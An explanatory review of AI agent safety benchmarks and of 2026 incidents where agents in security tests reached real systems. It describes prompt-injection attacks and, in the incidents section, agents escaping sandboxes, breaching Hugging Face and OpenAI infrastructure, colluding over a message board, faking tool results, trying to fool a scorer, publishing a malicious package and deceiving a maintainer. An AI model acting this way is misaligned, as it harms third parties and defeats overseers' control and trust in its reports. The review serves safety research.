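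Tests of coding agents have begun to measure harm as well as permission. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the problem as one of authorization, in which agents have to infer which actions are off limits because users rarely say. Given the same request to tidy up, three of four agents destroyed an old settings file. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized actions in 19.51% of cases across 20 combinations of agent and model, though its scenarios are designed to provoke them. In one data migration, all four combinations shown leaked the passwords or keys of a live system.

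*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives each run two scores. The first measures how far the agent went beyond what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. The second measures the consequences of the unauthorized actions, including whether they are reversible. Under this scoring, the ticket comment and the cancelled series could both be unauthorized but get very different scores for consequences.

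*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) checks the result directly. It makes a harmless request vaguer and adds a hidden test that passes only if a particular unintended harm has occurred. This avoids penalising a helpful extra, but the test detects only that harm. If the test for Marta's task checked for a cancelled series, an agent that deleted her holiday instead would appear harmless.

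## Which dangers do agent safety benchmarks cover, and which do they leave out?

VeriHarm-Bench tests for one chosen harm at a time, and most agent safety benchmarks work similarly. Their designers pick a danger, such as a criminal user or a malicious email, then decide which entities it threatens, which actions could cause the harm and how a scorer would detect it.

Suppose Petra Novak keeps the accounts of a small firm, and her agent can read email, make payments and send messages. A designer could test the agent's safety in at least three ways. Petra could ask it to send customers fake invoices. She could ask it to pay a real invoice that contains a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. Or a colleague could ask it for the staff's bank details without saying why he needs them. These tests roughly correspond to the benchmarks AgentHarm, AgentDojo and OpenAgentSafety, respectively.

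### Three definitions of harm

| | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | OpenAgentSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | The user asks for something harmful | An attacker hides instructions in data | The user or another person, with good or bad intentions |
| Entities | Whatever the synthetic tools return | Emails, calendars, files, chat messages, bookings, payments | Real files, web pages and messages inside a container |
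| Actions | Calls to 104 synthetic tools | Calls to about 100 functions | A browser, a command line, code, files and a messaging platform |
| Scorer | Rubrics written by people, partly applied by an LLM judge | Programs that check the environment's state | Programs and an LLM judge |
| Unsafe if | The agent completes the harmful task | The agent achieves the attacker's goal | The agent's work has a harmful result |

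*AgentHarm* (2024) measures both whether an agent will carry out a harmful request and whether it can. An agent that agreed to send fake invoices but botched them would look safer than one that succeeded. That is a reasonable way to measure the present danger, but an upgrade that improved only the agent's skill could make its safety score worse.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counts 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation. Each task requires two to eight tools. In the early results, GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with one. In 2026, Li and colleagues ran 50 of the public tasks with newer models. Of the 11 models that finished, ten had unsafe rates between 4% and 20%, while Grok 4.20 had a rate of 74%.

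*AgentDojo* tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which a third party puts instructions in data the agent reads. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. In one task described in Inspect Evals' later implementation, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. In one of the attacks it describes, the hidden text is an instruction to send a payment that reveals which music service the user subscribes to.

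The benchmark reports how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Programs check these outcomes because the hidden text might also fool an LLM judge. An attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's specific goal. If the hidden text confused Petra's agent into paying the right supplier twice, the attack would count as a failure, although the double payment might make the agent fail Petra's task.

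Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time with the original software and 31.4% of the time with Inspect Evals' implementation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 7.3% and 8.5%. A low rate shows resistance only to the attacks tested. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks designed for the new model succeeded far more often. Inspect Evals says its version leaves out stronger attacks developed by the US and UK governments because they aren't public.

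*OpenAgentSafety* (2025) has more than 350 tasks in eight risk categories. Its agents can do almost anything a person could do at a computer. Seven models behaved unsafely in between 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks the paper calls safety-vulnerable. Those rates exclude all other tasks, so they don't measure the chance of harm in an average run. The models are also from 2025, and OpenAgentSafety wasn't among the benchmarks Li and colleagues reran.

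### Ten risks in 40 benchmarks

Li and colleagues searched for agent safety benchmarks published up to March 2026 and analysed 40 of them. They defined ten risk categories and recorded which ones each benchmark was mainly designed to test. The category counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks have more than one main target.

| Risk | Benchmarks that mainly test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 4 | Petra orders fake invoices |
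| Prompt injection | 5 | An invoice contains hidden instructions |
| Mistakes with tools | 5 | The agent pays the wrong account |
| Misaligned goals and specification gaming | 4 | The agent alters the accounts to meet a target |
| Interaction between agents | 9 | A buying agent and a selling agent fix a price |
| Memory and stored information | 7 | An attacker plants a false bank number in the agent's memory |
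| Effects on the surroundings | 3 | A household robot starts a fire |
| Autonomy and control, including resistance to oversight | 6 | The agent evades its operators' control |
| Privacy | 6 | The agent shares salaries with a customer |
| Robustness | 0 | The agent refuses a request but obeys a reworded version |

Nine benchmarks test interaction between agents, but they are similar. All nine run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and give the agents a limited set of tools. Six measure only safety, not whether the agents do any useful work. None tests how one agent's error spreads through a group, such as a mistyped price that a second agent uses in a quote and a third puts in a contract.

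Six of the seven benchmarks that cover memory deal only with memory, and all six test deliberate attacks. None tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions through ordinary use. The three benchmarks about an agent's effects on its surroundings mostly put robots in simulated homes, so they barely cover damage to online services.

No benchmark is dedicated to robustness, although seven partly cover it. Li and colleagues recommend at least five rewordings of every test case and repeated runs. Without them, it is hard to know how much a safety score would change if the test cases were reworded or run again.

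In the main experiment on LPS-BENCH, the benchmark that included the ambiguous theatre booking, Chen, Hu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved safely in none of the scored prompt-injection cases. In a smaller experiment that reran ten of those cases, its safe rate was 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's safe rate fell from 94% on the full set to 20% on the ten. The choice of cases can hardly explain DeepSeek's change, because it had been safe in none of them before. The smaller experiment may have used different scoring criteria. If so, a safety verdict depends heavily on how the designers write the criteria.

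Li and colleagues also classified the benchmarks on six design choices, which they call axes.

| Design choice | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Where the pressure comes from | Data in the environment 13, other agents 9, the structure or incentives of the task 8, the agent's own tendencies 6, the user 4 |
| Realism of the environment | Sandbox 34, container with real tools 4, live systems 1, replies made up by a language model 1 |
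| What the agent can do | Limited tools 26, open-ended tools 7, planning with lasting memory 6, text only 1 |
| Scoring | Fixed rules 28, LLM judge 7, a mixture 4, human rubrics 1 |
| What counts as evidence | One action 16, a pattern across scenarios 11, the outcome 10, an underlying tendency 3 |
| Safety and usefulness | Safety only 24, reported separately 12, combined 3, tests for needless refusals 1 |

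An agent that refuses everything can get a perfect score on a benchmark that measures only safety, just as a silent agent passes some of τ-bench's tasks. Only two of the 40 benchmarks weight failures by severity, so the others can give small and large errors the same score, as τ-bench does.

Li and colleagues argue that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They compare OpenAgentSafety, where ordinary requests led to unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, with ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools and the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. But the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, models and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show that realism caused the gap. To find out, researchers would have to run the same tasks and models in both kinds of environment.

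The classification involves judgement. One author assigned the risk categories, and three language models then checked for errors. For 99.1% of the entries, none of the models suggested a change, but Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates the reliability because the models saw the existing answers. Li and colleagues also call LLM judges the dominant scoring method, although they count 28 benchmarks that use fixed rules and only seven that use LLM judges alone.

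### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the same models came out as safe on each. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, tests prompt injection. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach a performance target by breaking ethical or legal rules. The table shows the published unsafe rates for half of the models. The AgentDojo column may be reversed, for reasons given below.

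| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The team measured agreement with Kendall's W. Suppose $m$ benchmarks each rank $n$ models, and let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar{R}$ the average of those sums. Without ties,

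$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

If two benchmarks rank three models in the same order, the rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and $W = 1$. If the two orders are opposite, every model's ranks add up to 4, and $W = 0$. Unrelated rankings usually give a value above 0 because some agreement arises by chance, and with four benchmarks the average is 0.25.

For the 11 models with complete results, Li and colleagues report $W = 0.10$ and $p = 0.94$. The $p$-value means that unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement about 94% of the time. This is no evidence that the four benchmarks agree, but it doesn't prove that their rankings are unrelated. InjecAgent also adds very little to the comparison, because ten of the 11 models scored 0% on it.

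### When rankings should differ

AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses a criminal user, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to reach a target. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other, just as an employee who would never help a thief might still falsify a sales report. If two risks depend on different abilities or tendencies, good tests of them should sometimes rank models differently, so the rankings that Li and colleagues describe as contradictory may not conflict.

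Results from LPS-BENCH support this, since all 13 models ran in the same software with the same judge. With well-meaning users, GPT-5's average safe rate was 38.3% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 35.3%. With hostile users, GPT-5's was 31.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 69.5%. An overall safety ranking would hide that difference. Resistance to attacks would matter more to a firm whose agent answers emails from strangers than to one whose agent takes requests only from staff.

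Conflicting scores are harder to explain when two benchmarks test the same risk. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the worst possible score on AgentDojo and the best possible score on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues explain this by saying that highly capable agents follow every instruction, including hidden ones, but that doesn't explain why the same agents ignored the hidden instructions in InjecAgent.

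A simpler explanation is that the AgentDojo column is inverted. Li and colleagues calculated it as 1 minus the benchmark's security score. Inspect Evals describes that score as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but the same line calls it the attack success rate, which is the opposite. If the software records a successful attack as 1, the column shows the share of attacks that failed. The three models would then have resisted every attack, which fits their InjecAgent results. It would also fit the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, against which only 8.5% of the attacks succeeded.

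This is an inference from the published figures, and the error is unconfirmed. Li and colleagues checked that models rank similarly across AgentDojo's workspaces, but the rankings would be just as similar if the score were reversed.

The main finding depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo column. Recalculating $W$ from the rounded scores, with a correction for ties, gives about 0.19 for the table as published. The paper's 0.10 may come from a different treatment of ties. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises $W$ to about 0.56 ($p$ of about 0.01). Much of that rise comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the code, the result is weak evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

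### Looking for failures that a benchmark misses

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied gaps within benchmarks rather than disagreements between them. Their program, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list the ways an agent could go wrong with a given set of tools.

SafeAudit starts with sequences of tool calls and possible points of failure. For example, a user asks an email agent to forward some financial results to "the billing head". The agent searches the contacts and finds two people, one of whom is an outside contractor. It picks the first match and sends the confidential file to the contractor. SafeAudit generates 25 such patterns for an environment and turns each into 20 specific test cases, varying details such as the user's job and the wording of the request.

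To decide whether a benchmark already covers these 500 cases, the researchers turn the benchmark into rules. A language model reads each existing test case and writes a rule that would prevent the failure, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". The researchers keep a small set of rules that together cover the original cases, between 7 and 20 per environment. They then add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and remove every new case that the agent now handles safely. The uncovered rate is

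$$UR = \frac{\text{generated cases that are still unsafe after all the rules}}{\text{all generated cases}}$$

If the original tests had led to a rule to check ambiguous contacts, an agent that followed it would ask which billing head the user meant. If the agent still sent the file to the contractor, the case would count as uncovered.

The main experiment used three inexpensive models in 12 environments from three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of software tools. Each figure below is the average of the published rates for four environments.

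| Source of the rules | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

According to the paper's summary, existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. The rate is that high in 19 of the 36 combinations of model and environment, but in none of the AgentHarm combinations. In a further test on five Agent-SafetyBench environments, the strongest model, GPT-5, had uncovered rates of only 6.6% to 13.4%. ToolSafety is an odd choice for an audit of benchmarks, since Li and colleagues classify it mainly as training data.

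The uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In Agent-SafetyBench's health environment, it was 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% for GPT-5. The original tests were the same for both, so much of the difference probably comes from how well each model follows rules and applies them to new situations. If an agent ignores a relevant rule, the benchmark looks less complete than it is. A low rate doesn't necessarily show that the benchmark has good coverage either, because the agent might have handled the new cases safely without any rules.

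The uncovered rate also doesn't estimate how much of the danger in real use a benchmark misses. SafeAudit searches for difficult cases by instructing the language model to avoid failures that simple rules would easily block. A benchmark could therefore cover the most common accidents and still have a high uncovered rate.

The study is more convincing as a way of finding specific gaps. In one case, the user asks the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from another email, which may be malicious. The original benchmark did not include this pattern.

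To check how new the cases were, Chen, Yan and colleagues had language models classify each one by how the error arises, where in the agent's work it happens, and which detail separates the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the unsafe cases they found differed from everything in the original benchmark. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the language models' classifications.

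In all 36 combinations, SafeAudit also beat a language model that was simply asked for unsafe scenarios. Listing the steps of a task seems to reveal failures that people and models don't think of when they start from a general idea of danger. But the method can find only failures that are possible with the tools and entities in the environment.

### Why a behaviour goes unmeasured

Even a frequent kind of misbehaviour can have a reported rate of zero. The rate that a benchmark reports is roughly

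$$u = o \times a \times d$$

where $o$ is the share of runs in which the agent has an opportunity to cause the harm, $a$ is the chance that it does so when it has the opportunity, and $d$ is the chance that the scorer notices. Suppose Petra's agent would give a colleague the staff's bank details 40% of the time if he asked. If he asks in half of the test runs and the scorer catches half of the leaks, the reported rate is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 10\%$. If the test has no colleague, the reported rate is 0%, although the agent is exactly as indiscreet as before.

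Missing entities, missing actions and short runs reduce $o$, a lack of pressure reduces $a$, and missing checks reduce $d$. The table separates gaps that researchers have documented from examples inferred from how tests work.

| Cause | Documented gap | Inferred example |
|---|---|---|
| No entity to harm | Tests of effects on the surroundings rarely include online services | A supplier that exists only as an account number can't go bankrupt when Petra's agent fails to pay it |
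| No action to take | 26 of 40 benchmarks give agents only limited tools | Without a tool for deleting records, the agent can't hide a mistaken payment |
| No check on the result | Checks of the final outcome can miss unsafe steps | A test for one attacker's transfer ignores an unrequested payment to somebody else |
| Too short a run | No benchmark tests whether agents lose safety instructions when they condense a long history | The agent obeys a spending limit on the first invoice and forgets it by the three-hundredth |
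| No pressure to misbehave | Only eight of 40 benchmarks rely mainly on incentives or the structure of the task | The agent reports honest figures until a loan depends on them |

Agent safety benchmarks can leave out people whom an agent might harm. Li and colleagues found that benchmarks define harm largely from a Western, English-speaking perspective, and that none systematically compares safety across cultures, languages or legal systems. A message that is harmless in one country could endanger its recipient in another, and a test that doesn't represent where the recipient lives can't distinguish the two cases.

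Adding a tool to a benchmark can create a new danger to test. The US AI Safety Institute extended AgentDojo's email and calendar tasks with a version called Workspace Plus, which gives the agent a command line. According to Inspect Evals, this version has two more user tasks and one more attack. An agent in the original version might have been just as willing to carry out that attack, but its score couldn't reflect this because the agent had no command line.

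Even with the right tools, an agent may look safe because it lacks skill, as WebVoyager did on ST-WebAgentBench. In WASP, a test of attacks on web agents, attackers partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's task. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". An agent that is safe only for this reason could become dangerous when its developer improves it.

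Li and colleagues describe AgentLeak, which tests privacy in groups of agents. An audit of only the group's final output missed 41.7% of the violations, because the agents also passed private information to one another. If Petra's agent sent a full payroll file to a second agent, which then wrote a harmless summary, a scorer that read only the summary would miss the leak.

LPS-BENCH deals with this by giving an LLM judge the entire trace. The judge gave the same verdict as two human reviewers in 202 of the 210 runs on which they agreed. The sample leaves out the six runs on which they disagreed, so the judge's accuracy on the hardest cases is unknown.

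A test that ends after ten tool calls would miss two problems that can appear in longer runs. A harness that condenses a long history may drop an instruction such as "confirm before paying", and Li and colleagues cite a case of this outside a test. They also cite research in which models' refusal rates changed by 30% to 70% once the models were working with more than 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Li and colleagues recommend following each agent for at least ten sessions.

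Some agents behave well until breaking a rule would help them meet a target, and a benchmark that puts them under no such pressure can miss this. ODCV-Bench runs its scenarios in two versions. In one, the agent is told to achieve a result. In the other, the result is only rewarded through a performance measure. Some models behaved worse in the second version and devised unethical strategies that nobody had suggested.

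Agents can act unsafely even on ordinary requests. The 13 models tested on LPS-BENCH had an average safe rate of 7.35% when a well-meaning user left out a detail that the agent should have asked about. Their average safe rate was higher under all five kinds of attack, with a low of 27.3%.

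## What happened when agents acted outside the environment the test assumed?

In 2026, agents taking security tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AISI acted on real companies and people outside the test. In such a test, as in Cybench, an agent has to break into a practice target and often proves that it succeeded by retrieving a flag, a piece of secret data stored there. An agent's actions outside the test would not change its score, even with a scorer as strict as τ-bench's, which compares the whole database.

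| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers assumed agents could reach | A sealed container and a store of software packages | A simulated network without internet | A simulated network, and the internet for downloading tools |
| What agents reached | One another, the internet, Hugging Face, OpenAI's own systems | Real systems at three organisations | A public software project and real people |
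| Whether the score recorded it | No, the scorer checked only the flag | Anthropic gives no scores for these runs | AISI counted the actions separately |
| How the testers found out | Security alerts, after the victim had announced a break-in | A search of old transcripts | An alert about data leaving a test machine |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The ExploitGym benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work.

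In its technical report, OpenAI describes the environment it thought it had built, in which each agent worked in its own container without direct access to the internet. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI intended Artifactory only for this purpose, but the agents shared one copy of it. They used it to leave messages for one another, and from 8 July they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

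Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator control of part of its research infrastructure.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

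### A check that didn't exist

ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that for 30% to 40% of the targets, the weakness didn't give an attacker enough control to reach the flag, so an agent couldn't succeed by following the instructions.

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

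$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Impossible tasks probably explain only part of this ratio. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work for longer, and some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. In most benchmarks, an impossible task just produces an undeserved failure. Here, some agents had enough budget to spend several days looking for another way to pass.

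Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without attacking its target. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, so they expected the scorer to read each transcript and reject any flag not obtained through the intended weakness. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

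The agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs would show this.

The explanation from Wijk and colleagues fits the evidence better than the motive given in other accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. The agents did download private files from CyberGym, a closely related benchmark, but an answer would have been little use to agents that already had the flag and believed their task had no legitimate solution. The two motives overlap, since the record of an earlier run could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

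Their investigation also has weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search and summarise them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information, although they report that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

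### Scores and records that the agents affected

The scorer checked only the flag, so agents could have received the same point whether they solved their task, calculated the flag or helped to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues didn't closely examine the agents' final submissions, and many runs stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably before the agents could submit anything. The investigation therefore doesn't establish how many agents passed by cheating.

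Failures became harder to interpret too. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One reluctant agent gave in after another told it the result could save hundreds of agents. Its failure would have been poor evidence of what it could do alone.

The runs weren't independent either, although pass^k requires them to be. A discovery that one agent posted on the message board could change what hundreds of others did. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but they expected it to help the group.

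The agents also tampered with the records of their runs. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, contained a tool call whose result an agent had faked. All the cases they found were small tests that were easy to spot, but they say they could have missed subtler ones. But OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These accounts are hard to reconcile, because Wijk and colleagues believe a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they read.

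### Seven weeks of warnings

An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

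Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack. It announced the break-in on 16 July but, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity in its own systems. The next day, OpenAI found that its agents had taken some of the login credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in.

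ExploitGym's scores did not lead to the discovery. OpenAI now monitors models' reasoning more widely and estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Claude and three real organisations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own security test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that agents had broken into the systems of three organisations across six runs. All six used environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run security tests.

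Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to get out, while Claude could use an open connection that neither company knew about.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target in four runs and attacked the real company instead. It obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. Twice it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

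In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated.

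After failing to reach the target in its test, an unreleased Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of Claude's values. The false statement about the internet supports this view, since an agent in a simulated world can reasonably treat a realistic company as a practice target. The four Opus runs are evidence against it, because the agent continued after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 went too far, whatever the model believed about its environment.

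Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better to signs that a target is real, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison. Each model faced a different scenario and saw different evidence. A proper test would put all three models in the same sealed environment, give them the same clues and repeat each run many times.

The organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins, so the incidents might have remained unknown without the search of old transcripts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can. Anthropic says Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, but doesn't say how many had a working connection or led the agent to a real target. The search may also have missed cases.

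### AISI's 122 runs with live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had internet access by design and AISI had switched off the developers' security filters. Seven models attempted a challenge on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs.

AISI expected the agents to use the internet to download tools. In ten runs, AISI also counted a total of 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

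AISI had correctly described the connection, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, but it hadn't considered the maintainer as someone the agent might affect. Its instructions didn't forbid agents to deceive people or to use the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the information they needed.

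On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the source of traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no system monitoring the test as it ran. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which allowed it to report a count.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
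|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The share is 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, but these aren't reliable estimates of how often each model would do this again. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public instructions for using its accounts, which later agents found and followed, so the nine Mythos runs were not independent of each other.

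GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both AISI's incident and the attack on Hugging Face, but AISI's incident was not connected to the attack. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later clarified this and said the same about the incidents involving Irregular.

### What the incidents are evidence for

A single case is enough to prove that an agent can do something, or that designers have described a test wrongly. The maintainer's experience proves that an agent can invent people to get its code accepted, without any instruction to deceive. Anthropic stated in its prompt that the environment had no internet access, and one connection to a real company disproved this.

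These mistakes need different remedies. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in scope. But OpenAI's agents looked for ways around clear instructions about which weakness to use, so a written boundary isn't enough when an agent has a strong incentive to cross it. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment where it runs such tests. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

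The incidents don't show how often agents would do such things in ordinary use, because all three organisations had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model used the harness and instructions from OpenAI's public products. A rate from a security test could therefore be far too high for an office assistant. To estimate the assistant's rate, researchers would need many independent runs with its normal tasks and safeguards, and a way to detect actions outside the test. The incidents still matter for safety, because developers run their most capable models without those protections before release.

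## Can generated environments, real work and log reading show what fixed tests miss?

Anyone who designs a test in advance will leave something out, as AISI did when it didn't consider that its agents might deceive a software maintainer. Some researchers now have a language model invent the environment while the agent works. Others give agents a business to run for a simulated year, or study real jobs that people wanted done. A growing number search the traces of finished runs for behaviour that didn't affect the score.

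### A language model in place of the tools

ToolEmu (2023) was an early generated environment. Its tools exist only as written descriptions. When an agent calls one, a language model writes what the tool might have returned, and another model checks the trace for unsafe behaviour. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged could occur with real tools. The rest presumably involved an unrealistic tool response or a mistaken verdict.

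In τ-bench, tools report from a real database. In a generated environment, a language model $M$ writes the observation directly:

$$o_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far. The replies don't come from a database, so a simulated bank balance of £2,000 exists only as a sentence in $h_t$, and the model might generate a balance of £3,000 a few steps later. A final-state check has nothing to inspect, so a judge has to read the transcript.

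Anthropic's *Petri* gives the simulator more freedom. A researcher writes an instruction, such as "find out whether an accounting agent hides its own mistakes". An auditor, also a language model, then tests the target model. The auditor can send messages, set the target's standing instructions, create tools, write the tools' outputs, and roll back or end the conversation. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

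Suppose Petra Novak's agent has paid the wrong supplier. A Petri auditor can, halfway through the conversation, create a tool for deleting records. It can also mention that Petra reviews all payments at five o'clock, and write a confirmation if the agent deletes the payment record. If the agent admits the mistake instead, the auditor can roll the conversation back and raise the stakes. The announcement of *Petri* argues that testing only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters, and that building each test by hand takes a lot of engineering.

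Petri is better at finding what a model might do than at measuring how often it does it, because the auditor can keep trying until something happens. *Bloom*, a companion program by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), is meant to measure frequency. The researcher picks one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios that could bring it out, then reports how often it occurs and how severe it is. The team published results for four behaviours in 16 models. Anthropic also sees such programs as a way to replace tests that have leaked into training data or become too easy for models.

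Bloom's scores correlated strongly with labels that the team had assigned by hand, and they separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. That is good evidence that the judge recognises the behaviour when it sees it. It is much weaker evidence that the measured frequency applies outside the test, since this depends on which scenarios the program generates. If $u(x)$ is the chance of misconduct in scenario $x$ and $q(x)$ is the share of generated scenarios of that kind, the measured rate is

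$$\hat{u} = \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

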